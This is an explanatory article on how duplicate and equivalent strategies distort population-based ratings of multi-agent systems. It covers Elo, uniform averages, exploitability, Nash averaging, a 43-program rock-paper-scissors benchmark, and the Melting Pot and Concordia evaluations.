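# Population-based evaluation of multi-agent systems: how equivalent strategies change the results

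## Populations, symmetric games and equivalent strategies

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers act, and the result for each one depends on what the others do. The agents may be chess programs, bidding algorithms, robots that share a task, or language models whose answers people compare side by side. Evaluators often score such agents by assembling a population of them, playing its members against one another and condensing the results into one number per agent. This is convenient, but when several members of the population do the same thing, an ordinary average counts that behaviour several times, and the ranking can change even though nobody has measured anything new. Most of the proposed fixes come from game theory and voting theory.

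### Why an agent has no score of its own

How well a strategy does in a game depends on the strategies the other players use. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods for studying games by simulation, treat this as true by definition and illustrate it with a running example. Three bidders compete for three goods, which are sold one at a time to the highest bidder. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to its holdings. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald simulated every combination 10,000 times. Against two opponents who both used 0.3, a bidder earned 51.5 with 0.3, 44.2 with 0.5 and 28.9 with 0.7. Against two opponents who both used 0.7, the same fractions earned 28.0, 29.9 and 22.0, so the best choice changed from 0.3 to 0.5.

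Anyone who wants a single number for a strategy therefore has to assume something about the opponents. One can assume the worst, assume they play rationally, or collect a population and average over it. This dependence on opponents is especially awkward for programs that learn by playing. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one training algorithm, run twice with different random seeds, can produce negotiators with different conventions for making offers. So opponents trained with the same algorithm may play differently from one run to the next.

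A population-based evaluation starts from a payoff matrix, a table with one row and one column per agent. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the average result of agent $i$ against agent $j$ over many games. This table defines a second game, the meta-game, in which each player picks an agent from the population and receives the payoff in the table. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) builds meta-games from the win/loss ratios of, for example, different versions of the Go program AlphaGo. It uses "agent" and "strategy" as synonyms, which makes sense because a player of the meta-game only picks an agent. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates models, tasks and prompts in the same way, so a benchmark question can also be a strategy.

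### Symmetric zero-sum games and the usual ratings

Much of the theory concerns two-player games that are symmetric and zero-sum. In a symmetric game the players have the same options, and swapping the players swaps their payoffs. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Together these conditions make the payoff matrix $A$ antisymmetric ($A_{ij} = -A_{ji}$), so every agent gets 0 against itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) puts win probabilities into this form by subtracting one half or taking the logarithm of the odds.

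Chess is not quite symmetric, since White moves first, but its meta-game can be symmetric. Li and Wellman's procedure achieves this by assigning the agents to the seats at random and averaging over the assignments. A strategy's payoff then depends only on the mix of strategies it faces, not on who plays it. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives this as the advantage of the symmetric case.

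Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest interesting example. With +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Here, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is a random choice among the population's members that at least ties, on average, with each of them. Such a strategy always exists, and there may be many.

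The simplest rating is the uniform average, which does not use equilibria. It is the mean of an agent's row, with every opponent counted once. Li and Wellman call the equal weights questionable because the opponents are not equally relevant. A result against an obviously flawed program counts as much as one against a program that somebody might actually meet.

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, give each player $i$ a number $r_i$ and predict that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

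$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 Elo points means a predicted win rate of about 0.76. After each game, the loser transfers points to the winner in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a step size of 32, the favourite in that pairing gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, write that this procedure is usually understood as a running estimate of the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each player has one fixed strength and that the difference between two strengths determines the odds. Because only differences matter, adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction.

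One number per player cannot represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between paper and rock, but paper always wins.

### Swapping players and relabelling strategies

"Symmetry" has two senses here, one of which concerns the players. If two people trade seats in rock-paper-scissors, each faces the same game that the other faced. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2025) traces this idea of a "totally symmetric" game to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944.

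The other sense of symmetry concerns the names of the strategies. If "rock" is replaced by "paper", "paper" by "scissors" and "scissors" by "rock" for both players, "paper beats rock" becomes "scissors beats paper", which is also true, and the rest of the table remains correct too. A relabelling symmetry is a renaming like this that leaves the payoffs unchanged. The general definition, which Tewolde and colleagues take from Nash's 1951 paper, allows renaming strategies and exchanging players at the same time. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Exchanging the players alone changes the game, but also swapping heads and tails for one player restores it. Matching Pennies therefore has symmetries without being totally symmetric.

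*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) extends the idea to games that last many steps and show each player only part of the situation. Under its definition, two players are of the same type if some relabelling of players, states, actions and observations exchanges them and transforms the value of every possible policy accordingly. In a single-move game, this reduces to the payoff-preserving relabelling above. Because the condition must hold for every policy, a difference in how two robots behave under one trained policy does not by itself show that their positions in the game differ.

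If a relabelling symmetry maps one strategy onto another, any rating method that uses only payoffs, and not names, must rate the two equally. In rock-paper-scissors, the rotation maps each strategy onto the next, so all three must tie. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the only way to play that respects this rotation is to choose uniformly at random.

### Four kinds of equivalence

People who say that two agents are "basically the same" can mean several things, and the remedies depend on which they mean.

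An exact clone of a strategy has the same payoffs as the original against every opponent in the population, even if the two programs have entirely different code. In an antisymmetric matrix, every strategy ties with itself, so two clones also tie with each other. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the standard requirement in the voting tradition is identical performance only against opponents outside the group of clones, so one clone may beat another. A rating method is clone invariant if adding a clone changes no rating and the clone receives the same rating as its original.

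A mixture is a strategy whose payoffs match those of a random choice among other strategies with fixed probabilities. A player who tosses a coin between rock and paper earns +0.5 against rock, −0.5 against paper and 0 against scissors, which is the average of the first two rows of the table. Balduzzi and colleagues call such an agent redundant because the population can produce its results without it. A clone is the special case in which one strategy has all the probability. Mixture invariance, a term from Marris and colleagues, requires that the mixture's rating be the average of the existing ratings, weighted by the same probabilities, and that the existing ratings not change. The uniform average does not meet this requirement, because adding the coin-tosser lowers rock's average from 0 to −0.125 and raises paper's from 0 to +0.125.

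A near-clone has payoffs that differ only slightly from another strategy's. In practice, most clones are near-clones, because measured payoffs contain noise and developers release variants rather than copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) defines clones this way, as agents that perform similarly but not necessarily identically. When the data are rankings instead of scores, a near-clone needs a different definition. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests rating methods with near-clones that are ranked directly before or directly after the original on every task.

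Near-clones can distort results as much as exact clones. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 across three tasks. Adding a variant of the third task, on which each agent's score differs by one point from their score on the original, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88 and reverses the ranking.

Strategies that are equivalent under relabelling need not be clones. Rock and paper are equivalent in this sense because the rotation maps one onto the other, but paper beats rock. If an evaluator removed paper as a duplicate of rock, no remaining strategy would beat rock. In cooperative games, players who treat equivalent strategies as duplicates can lower their own payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues describe two players who each pick a colour without communicating. If both pick yellow, both pick blue or both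 pick green, each earns 12; if both pick red, each earns 10; otherwise they earn nothing. Yellow, blue and green are equivalent under relabelling, but a player who picks yellow and a partner who picks blue earn nothing. Players who cannot tell these three colours apart, and so choose among them at random, match one time in three and earn 4 each on average, so they do better by both picking red.

Clones, mixtures and near-clones are all defined relative to a population, and a new opponent can undo the equivalence. Suppose an evaluator of rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock scores scissors and lizard against a pool that contains only rock and paper. Both lose to rock and beat paper, so they are exact clones. If Spock joins the pool, they are no longer equivalent, because Spock beats scissors and loses to lizard. The earlier results contained no evidence of this difference. Balduzzi and colleagues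 make a similar observation about ordinary rock-paper-scissors. In games between rock and paper alone, rock simply looks worse, and the cycle appears only when scissors is added. An agent that appears worse than another may always be part of a cycle that the population does not yet show. This limits every method that detects duplicates from results. Such a method can establish only that two agents are equivalent against the current population, so anyone who deletes one of them risks removing an agent that a later opponent would have distinguished from the other.

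### A second scissors

Adding a second, identical scissors strategy to a population of rock, paper and scissors gives the payoff table an extra row and column. These repeat the existing scissors entries, so they add no information.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors 1 | Scissors 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Scissors 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
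| Scissors 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one scissors, each strategy averages 0. Adding a second puts rock first and paper last, because rock beats both scissors and paper loses to both. Scissors still averages 0. Copying a strategy in a cycle typically benefits the strategy that beats it, and more copies increase the distortion. With $k$ scissors, rock averages $(k-1)/(k+2)$, which is 0.75 for ten scissors and approaches 1, the score of an agent that beats every other agent, as $k$ grows.

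The tie broke because adding a second scissors removed a symmetry of the game. In the original game, rotating the names of the three options left the payoffs unchanged, so any rating that ignores names had to treat the options alike. The rotation no longer works in the enlarged game because it would rename rock as paper, and rock now beats two options while paper beats one. The only remaining symmetry swaps the two copies of scissors. It forces the copies to tie but doesn't constrain rock and paper, so a rating method can separate them. A method can also keep them tied, since an equilibrium of the enlarged game can play rock and paper a third of the time each, split the remaining third between the copies of scissors, and leave every payoff at 0.

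Elo ratings shift in the same way. *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, by Balduzzi and colleagues, gives an example with three agents in a cycle. Each agent beats the next 90% of the time, so all three have the same rating. Adding a second copy of one agent lowers the rating of the agent it beats and raises the rating of the agent that beats it.

### When copies leave Elo ratings alone

Duplicating a player does not always change Elo ratings. Suppose that all pairs play equally often and that data are unlimited. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the ratings are then stable if and only if, for each player, the predicted win probabilities against all opponents add up to the same total as the true ones. If every prediction is correct, a duplicated opponent adds the same amount to both totals, so the ratings stay the same. The totals can also match when predictions are wrong but the errors cancel, with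 the prediction too high against one opponent and too low against another. Duplicating an opponent then doubles one of the errors, so the totals no longer match and the ratings must shift until they do.

If one rating per player fits the data exactly, adding copies of a player doesn't change the differences between ratings. The ratings may all shift by the same amount, because they are commonly set to average zero. For example, if three players are rated 100, 0 and −100, duplicating the strongest changes their ratings to 75, −25 and −125, with the copy also at 75, but every prediction stays the same.

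An exact fit is a strong condition. The test that Balduzzi and colleagues derive amounts to this: if any three players $i$, $j$ and $k$ meet once each, a loop of wins in one direction must be exactly as likely as a loop in the other. With $p_{ij}$ for the true probability that $i$ beats $j$,

$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki} = p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji}.$$

A cycle violates it at once. With win rates of 90% around the loop, the left side is 0.729 and the right side 0.001.

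A violation can also occur without a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but under the model the first two results imply that A beats C only about 57% of the time. With one copy of each player, the best-fitting ratings give A about a 78% chance of beating C. Lanctot and colleagues report that this prediction falls to about 63% with ten copies of B, because most games then involve B and the single pairing of A with C has little effect on the ratings.

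In that example, the three players keep their order and only the gaps between them are wrong. Tang and colleagues explain why by showing that Elo ranks players by their average win rate when all pairs play equally often and data are unlimited. If the stronger of any two players also does at least as well as the weaker one against every opponent, no number of copies can reverse their order. Without this condition, copies can change the order even when there is no cycle. For example, suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 52% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. B has the higher average because it beats C so often, but A overtakes B if the population contains seven copies of B. Tang and colleagues also warn that if some pairs meet more often than others, Elo can give the wrong order even with unlimited data and a game in which the stronger player does at least as well against every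 opponent.

Real results seem to violate the model. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, from chess, Go, tennis and Scrabble to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. They fitted ratings on half of the games and checked whether those ratings still improved predictions on the other half after a fresh fit there, which should not happen if the model is true. They rejected the model on all eight datasets. For Chatbot Arena, with 129 language models and about 1.5 million votes, this first version of the test did not reject the model, but a second version with different added variables did. The misfit there also looks small in practice, since five rating systems, some of them able to represent cycles, predicted the votes almost equally well. Duplicates can therefore change the ratings of language models in principle, but the test does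 not measure by how much. Duplicates can also change the results through noise, because two copies of one language model will rarely earn the same rating from a limited number of votes.

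## A benchmark of 43 rock-paper-scissors programs

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws at random breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. To win, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's throws, but acting on that pattern can make the player's own throws predictable. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) turned this trade-off into a benchmark in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent plays matches of 1,000 throws against each of 43 programs. Each throw is worth +1, 0 or −1, so match scores range from −1,000 to +1,000.

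The programs come from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Eighteen are deliberately simple "seed" programs. For example, Rockbot always plays rock, Rotatebot cycles through the three options in order, Pibot plays a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi, and Copybot plays the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. The other 25 are competition entries. Different programmers wrote most of them independently, but a few people entered two programs each.

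Two of the entries, Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, have related designs. Iocaine Powder, Dan Egnor's winner of the first competition, predicts the opponent's next throw in several ways, such as counting past throws or finding an earlier stretch of the match that resembles the latest one. It derives six strategies from each prediction, which differ in how far they second-guess the opponent, and plays the strategy that would have done best so far. Greenberg, Andrzej Nagorko's winner of the second competition, extends Iocaine Powder with more predictions and better history matching.

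### Average result and worst result

Lanctot and colleagues score an agent in two ways. Its population return is its mean match result over the 43 programs, which is the uniform average under another name. Its within-population exploitability is the largest amount that any one of the 43 wins against it. With $u(i,j)$ for the average match result of $i$ against $j$,

$$\text{return}(i) = \frac{1}{43}\sum_{j} u(i,j), \qquad \text{exploitability}(i) = \max_{j}\, u(j,i).$$

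The aggregate score is the return minus the exploitability. Both are in points per match, so subtracting one from the other makes sense. The score weights them equally, but Lanctot and colleagues mention that other weights may suit other purposes.

Measuring a program's full exploitability would require a search over every possible opponent. To estimate how much exploitability is missed by testing only against the 43 programs, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each program separately and recorded the best result. On average, the best trained agent won 420.3 points per match, and the most damaging opponent from the population won 316.1. Testing against the population therefore reveals about three quarters of the exploitability that the trained agents reveal, and the trained agents may not reveal all of it.

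The learning agents in the benchmark differ a lot in their preparation for the game. PopRL, the population-trained learner, is a neural network that practised against all 43 programs and a second learner of the same kind. It also learned to identify its opponent. The language model, Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, had no training on the game. It predicted the opponent's next throw from a text history of the match, and the agent then played the throw that beats it. The regret minimiser chooses during the match among simple rules, such as playing what beats the opponent's previous throw, and is designed to do about as well as the best rule would have done in hindsight. Q-learning, one of the baselines, learned only by playing another Q-learner.

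| Agent | Population return | Exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.01 | 250.00 |
| PopRL | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Biopic (third among the programs) | 196.37 | 36.67 | 159.70 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Regret minimiser | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Randbot (random throws) | 0.23 | 1.20 | −0.96 |
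| Q-learning, ten-throw memory | −0.52 | 8.62 | −9.14 |
| Rockbot | −610.12 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.12 |

Random play comes 17th among the 43 programs, ahead of several serious entries. One of these, Predbot, averages 167 points per match but loses 268 to the opponent it does worst against. A loss to a single opponent lowers the aggregate as much as a loss of the same size in every match. The paper prints Q-learning's aggregate as 8.10, which does not match its two components.

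Researchers still use the same population. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write programs for the game. In each of 20 rounds, the method computes an equilibrium among the programs written so far and prompts the model to write a new program that beats it. The variant with the best aggregate score, 122.1, had a return of 159.8 minus an exploitability of 37.7. Another variant, which improves the programs by evolutionary search, had a lower exploitability of 25.2 but a return of only 50.5. Hennes, Li and colleagues attribute the low return to the equilibrium, which gives weak programs little weight, so new programs gain little by exploiting them. An agent that used Gemma 3 27B in the way Chinchilla was used scored 126.0.

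Gemini's best program had a return of 238.3, between the second and third of the original 43. It was the best of several runs, judged by results against these same programs, so the figure somewhat overstates its strength. Both language models date from 2025, and the results are weak evidence of how models released in late 2026 would do.

### What a copy does to each score

The published scores contain some suspiciously similar pairs.

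| Program | Population return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| SweetRock | 146.25 | 41.21 |
| Piedra | 146.08 | 41.44 |
| Markov5 | 111.19 | 18.72 |
| MarkovBails | 111.19 | 17.60 |
| Marble | 148.66 | 240.99 |
| Granite | 149.25 | 241.84 |

Two programs can have similar totals without being near-clones, since different results can have the same mean. Their results against language models give a little more evidence. Chinchilla 70B won 123.0 points per match against Marble and 128.6 against Granite, 45.3 against SweetRock and 44.7 against Piedra, and lost 19.3 to Markov5 and 21.1 to MarkovBails. In the tests by Hennes and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B also did almost equally well against the two members of each pair. The smallest Chinchilla model is an exception, as it beat Marble by 20.6 and lost to Granite by 16.8. Luck matters here, since these figures average only ten matches and a single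 match between two random players has a standard deviation of about 26 points. The pairs are probably near-clones, though comparing their full rows of results would give better evidence.

How much could copies matter? What follows is arithmetic on the definitions, as an illustration, and not the outcome of new matches. Suppose that an agent has an average of $m$ over 43 programs and scores $x$ against one of them. If the population gains a copy of that program, the agent's average changes by

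$$\frac{x - m}{44}.$$

Greenberg averages 288.15 points. If it wins all 1,000 throws against some program, adding a copy of that program raises its average by $(1000 - 288.15)/44$, or about 16 points. Adding a copy of a program it ties with lowers its average by about 6.5 points.

These changes do not necessarily alter the ranking. If Iocaine also won all 1,000 throws against the duplicated program, its average would rise by about 17 points, and Greenberg's lead would shrink only from 33.2 to 32.4. Copies change the order of two agents only when those agents score differently against the copied program.

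Public results for Chinchilla 70B and Gemma 3 27B against every program show how extra copies of one program can change a ranking. Chinchilla averages 201.0 points per match and Gemma 193.2. Against an entry called Inocencio, however, Gemma won 568.8 points per match and Chinchilla 382.1. Part of that difference may be chance, since results against Inocencio vary widely among the models, with no clear relation to size. Adding two copies of Inocencio to the population would put Gemma ahead, by 209.9 to 209.0. The similar pairs already in the population have much less effect. Without Granite, Piedra and MarkovBails, both averages rise by about 11 points, and Chinchilla's lead changes from 7.8 to 7.5.

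Weak programs cause a larger imbalance, even if they are not copies of one another. Chinchilla gets about two thirds of its total from six of the 43 programs, including Rockbot, Rotatebot and Copybot. Its population return therefore depends mostly on how thoroughly it beats a few very predictable opponents and how many of them the population includes.

Adding copies of any program leaves exploitability unchanged, because exploitability is a maximum over opponents. If the worst opponent takes 45.8 points from Chinchilla, a second copy of it takes the same 45.8. Copies can still change the aggregate score, because it also includes the return. Eight extra copies of Inocencio would be enough to put Gemma ahead of Chinchilla on the aggregate as well.

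One limit to this protection is noise. Random play has a true exploitability of zero, but Lanctot and colleagues measured 9.31 for it in their baseline runs, which they attribute partly to taking a maximum over noisy estimates. If an evaluator measures a copy in fresh matches, the copy adds another noisy estimate, which can raise the maximum slightly by luck. Playing more matches per pair reduces the problem.

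The other limit is that exploitability is not mixture invariant, although it is clone invariant when payoffs are exact. In a population where one program always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, each loses 1,000 to one of the others, so each has an exploitability of 1,000. Suppose a fourth program tosses a coin before each match and then plays either rock throughout or paper throughout. Its worst opponent is the paper program, to which it loses 1,000 half the time and ties otherwise, so its exploitability is 500. Mixture invariance would require 1,000, the average for the rock and paper programs.

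Exploitability is a maximum, so it is also sensitive to deleting opponents. Predbot wins the most against Gemma 3 27B, at 67.2 points per match, followed by Halbot at 55.9. If an evaluator dropped Predbot as a duplicate of another opponent, Gemma's exploitability would fall by about 11 points although Gemma had not changed. The uniform average is instead sensitive to having many similar opponents, and weighting the opponents by an equilibrium is one attempt to correct for that.

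### Related programs in the training and test sets

Copies cause a different problem when an experimenter trains on part of the population and tests generalisation on the rest. Lanctot and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind.

In one, they chose 30 programs at random, trained a neural network to predict those programs' throws, and then tested it on the 13 others. They repeated this with ten different splits. The network never learned which program it was watching and had to work from the throws alone. It predicted 69.1% of throws in matches between training programs and 55.7% in matches between held-out programs, where guessing would give 33.3%. They also mixed the two groups:

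| | Opponent from training set | Opponent held out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted program from training set | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| Predicted program held out | 57.8% | 55.7% |

Prediction accuracy falls by about two percentage points when the opponent is unfamiliar, and by more than eleven when the program being predicted is unfamiliar. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that the programs share structure that a network can learn.

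This is a fair conclusion, but the shared structure may include similarities between related programs. If Marble is in the training set, Granite is in the test set, and the two play alike, the network has in effect already trained on Granite. Its accuracy there is then little evidence of how it would do against a program by a different author with a new idea. Random splits often separate relatives. If a held-out program has one relative, the chance that the relative is among the 30 training programs is 30 out of 42, or 71%.

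If the three pairs with matching scores are counted as related, along with Greenberg and Iocaine, then on average 1.7 of the 13 held-out programs have their partner in the training set. If the network predicts these programs as well as it predicts training programs, its accuracy on the other held-out programs would be roughly 53.6% instead of 55.7%. So these four pairs cannot explain most of the success on held-out programs. Looser relationships could explain more of it, since several entries use the same basic technique, such as Markov chains, which predict the next throw from the last few.

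The other experiment measured winning instead of prediction. A learning agent called IMPALA reached a population return of about 220 when it was trained and tested on all 43 programs. When it was trained on 33 and tested on the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130 across 50 splits. The drop shows that much of what it had learned was specific to its training opponents. Here too, a held-out program's relative was usually in the training set (33 times out of 42), so the drop might be larger against unrelated programs.

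PopRL, which builds on IMPALA, scored 247.02 against the same 43 programs it trained on. Neither the language model Chinchilla nor the regret minimiser trained against them, so comparing PopRL's score directly with Chinchilla's 155.20 is a bit unfair. PopRL's third place shows that a network can learn to handle these particular opponents.

Language models have a less visible connection to the test population. The competition programs have been public for more than 20 years, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for rock-paper-scissors. The best program it wrote runs 32 predictors at once and relies on those that have recently been right, which is close to Iocaine's design. Hennes and colleagues point out that the model still had to write a response to a specific mixture of opponents it had not seen before, but the building blocks of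 that response may have come from the programs used for the test. With a conventional learner, experimenters can keep related programs on the same side of the train-test split if they know which ones are related, but they cannot choose a language model's training data.

### Melting Pot and Concordia

Each rock-paper-scissors match has two players with opposed interests, but many multi-agent settings have more players, whose interests partly agree. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark that covers such mixed-motive games along with purely competitive and purely cooperative ones. It puts the agents under test into a game with background agents that the designers trained beforehand. The game world is called a substrate, and a substrate combined with a background population is called a scenario.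 Researchers may train on the substrate as much as they like, but not with the background agents. The first version had about 85 scenarios on 21 substrates. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 250 scenarios on over 50 substrates and added games in which players have different roles.

Each scenario fixes how many seats go to tested agents, who are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. What counts as good play can depend on this proportion. In Clean Up, players earn reward by eating apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. When three tested agents join four background agents that only clean, the tested agents should eat. When four tested agents join three background agents that never clean, some of the tested agents have to clean. The score is the mean reward of the tested agents only.

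In these games, copies of an agent can play in the same game as well as appear in a list of opponents. Agapiou and colleagues fill each tested seat with a separate draw from the trained agents, so one agent can occupy several seats. The 2021 version also has "universalization" scenarios, in which copies of a single policy take every seat. An agent that always eats and never cleans does very badly in them. These copies are deliberate, because the scenarios test what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

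Duplicate scenarios can distort the scores. Leibo and colleagues rescale the results on each scenario so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then average over the scenarios of each substrate. One substrate is an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect items before they confront one another. Apart from the universalization tests, it has five scenarios. The background agents all play rock in the first, all play paper in the second and all play scissors in the third. In the fourth they are a mixture of these specialists, and in the fifth they try to counter what they see others collecting. The first four scenarios therefore reward much the same skill, noticing what a specialist is collecting and picking the counter, and they carry 80% of the weight in the substrate's average.

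Like rock and paper, the three single-item scenarios are equivalent under relabelling but are not clones, so an evaluator should not keep only one. An agent that always collects paper does very well against rock specialists and very badly against scissors specialists, and an evaluator needs all three scenarios to see that it has learned nothing about its opponents. Averaging the three scores and counting the result as one scenario would keep this check, and would raise the weight of the fifth scenario from one fifth to one third.

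Other substrates have similar pairs. One coordination game has a scenario with background agents that always choose Bach and another with agents that always choose Stravinsky. In Capture the Flag, the tested team faces two background teams that learned from the same rewards with different training algorithms. These two teams may play differently or nearly alike, and we would need their results to tell. Leibo and colleagues write that a ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes, and they describe their own averaging as a simple choice among many. Their averaging formula gives duplicated scenarios extra weight, but we can't tell from the averages alone how far the published ranking would move if someone grouped the duplicates.

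*Melting Pot Contest* reports on a 2023 competition that used this suite. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-based successor, the 2024 Concordia contest. Agents in the Concordia contest negotiate prices, agree on a pub or decide whether to strike, and a language model acting as game master determines what happens. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which all ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

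Concordia keeps the resident and visitor modes. Its 14 held-out scenarios vary the time, place and number of players in five basic situations. Scores run from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its theoretical maximum, so a new entrant cannot change other agents' scores by setting a new extreme, as it can in the 2021 Melting Pot scores. But Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo ratings, computed from which agent did better in each pairwise comparison, so much the same result can count twice when two scenarios vary the same situation. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public development scenarios than on the held-out ones, which suggests that their agents had adapted to details of the public versions even though the basic situations were the same.

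The five highest-rated agents then played one another and a baseline agent. The first-stage leader, which had a rating of 1588, came last of the six by Elo, and the agent that had been fourth won. The leader's advantage did not hold against the new set of opponents, but the scenarios had also changed, so the result does not isolate the effect of the population.

The finalists played against one another, so a team that had placed two near-identical agents in the final would have supplied a larger share of everyone's results. Concordia's rules reduce this risk. Each participant could contribute to only one team, and the organisers could disqualify entries that overlapped significantly. The old rock-paper-scissors competitions had let people enter two programs. Limiting each person to one team does not stop separate teams from building similar agents, though. Teams watched the public leaderboard,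 tried to guess from the names of leading agents how they worked, and adjusted their own designs, so their agents may have grown more alike.

In resident mode, most of the other players are copies of the agent under test, so an agent that recognises them can cooperate with them specifically. Secret AIgent included a clone detector for this purpose, and another agent, Sherlock, switched strategies depending on whether the other players appeared to be copies of itself. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first stage.

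## Nash averaging on Go programs and Atari agents

A uniform average is sensitive to copies, and exploitability depends on a single opponent. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a method that lies between the two. It weights each opponent using an equilibrium of the meta-game, then rates each agent by its weighted average result.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" proposes three properties for an evaluation method. It should be invariant, so that redundant copies of agents or tasks make no difference, and continuous, so that small changes in the data have small effects. It should also be interpretable, which the paper describes as hard to define but takes to mean that the ratings agree with intuition in simple cases. Invariance is useful in practice because evaluators can include every agent and task they have without curating the benchmark.

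### Weights from an equilibrium

The method starts from the probability $p_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ and converts it to log-odds:

$$A_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}.$$

An even contest gives 0, a win rate of 73% gives 1 and a win rate of 99% gives 4.6. The loser's entry is the same number with a minus sign, so the matrix is antisymmetric. In the meta-game, the payoff is the log-odds of one player's agent, or random mix of agents, against the other's. A mix with weights $w_j$ is an equilibrium strategy if it at least ties with every agent:

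$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,w_j \le 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Several mixes may pass this test. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads the weight most evenly and is always unique. If two different equilibrium mixes shared the highest entropy, a half-and-half blend of them would also be an equilibrium in this kind of game and would have even higher entropy, which is a contradiction.

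An agent's rating, or Nash average, is its expected payoff against the maximum-entropy mix $w^*$:

$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,w^*_j.$$

No rating can exceed 0, and every agent with positive weight has a rating of exactly 0. This is because the mix ties with itself, so the weighted average of the ratings is 0, and a negative rating for any agent with positive weight would pull that average below 0. According to Marris and colleagues, Nash averaging is a rediscovery of a voting method called maximal lotteries, extended to arbitrary two-player zero-sum payoffs.

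Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every agent's uniform average is 0, as in rock-paper-scissors, all agents get equal weight and tie. They also prove that if one number per agent explains all the log-odds exactly, as the Elo model assumes, the top agent gets all the weight, and every other agent's rating is its distance below the top.

Results between these two cases can be less intuitive. Take again the three players of whom A beats B 55% of the time and C 52% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A has a winning record against both, so Nash averaging gives A all the weight and rates each player only on its results against A. B's rating is then −0.20 and C's is −0.08, so C ranks above B even though B's record against C is the most lopsided result in the table. Nash averaging does put A first however many copies of each player the population contains, while under Elo the order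 of A and B depends on those numbers.

### The second scissors, solved

Rock-paper-scissors with two identical scissors programs is small enough to solve by hand. Let $r$ and $p$ be the weights on rock and paper, and let $s$ be the total weight on both scissors. With a payoff of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium conditions are

$$\text{rock: } s - p \le 0, \qquad \text{paper: } r - s \le 0, \qquad \text{scissors: } p - r \le 0.$$

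Together the conditions require $s \le p \le r \le s$, so all three weights are one third. They do not restrict how the two scissors divide their third. The most even division is half each, so the weights change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6). Every rating was 0 before the copy was added and is still 0 afterwards. Balduzzi and colleagues work through the same game with win rates of 99%. In their version, the uniform average of the log-odds rates one uncopied agent at +1.15 and the other at −1.15.

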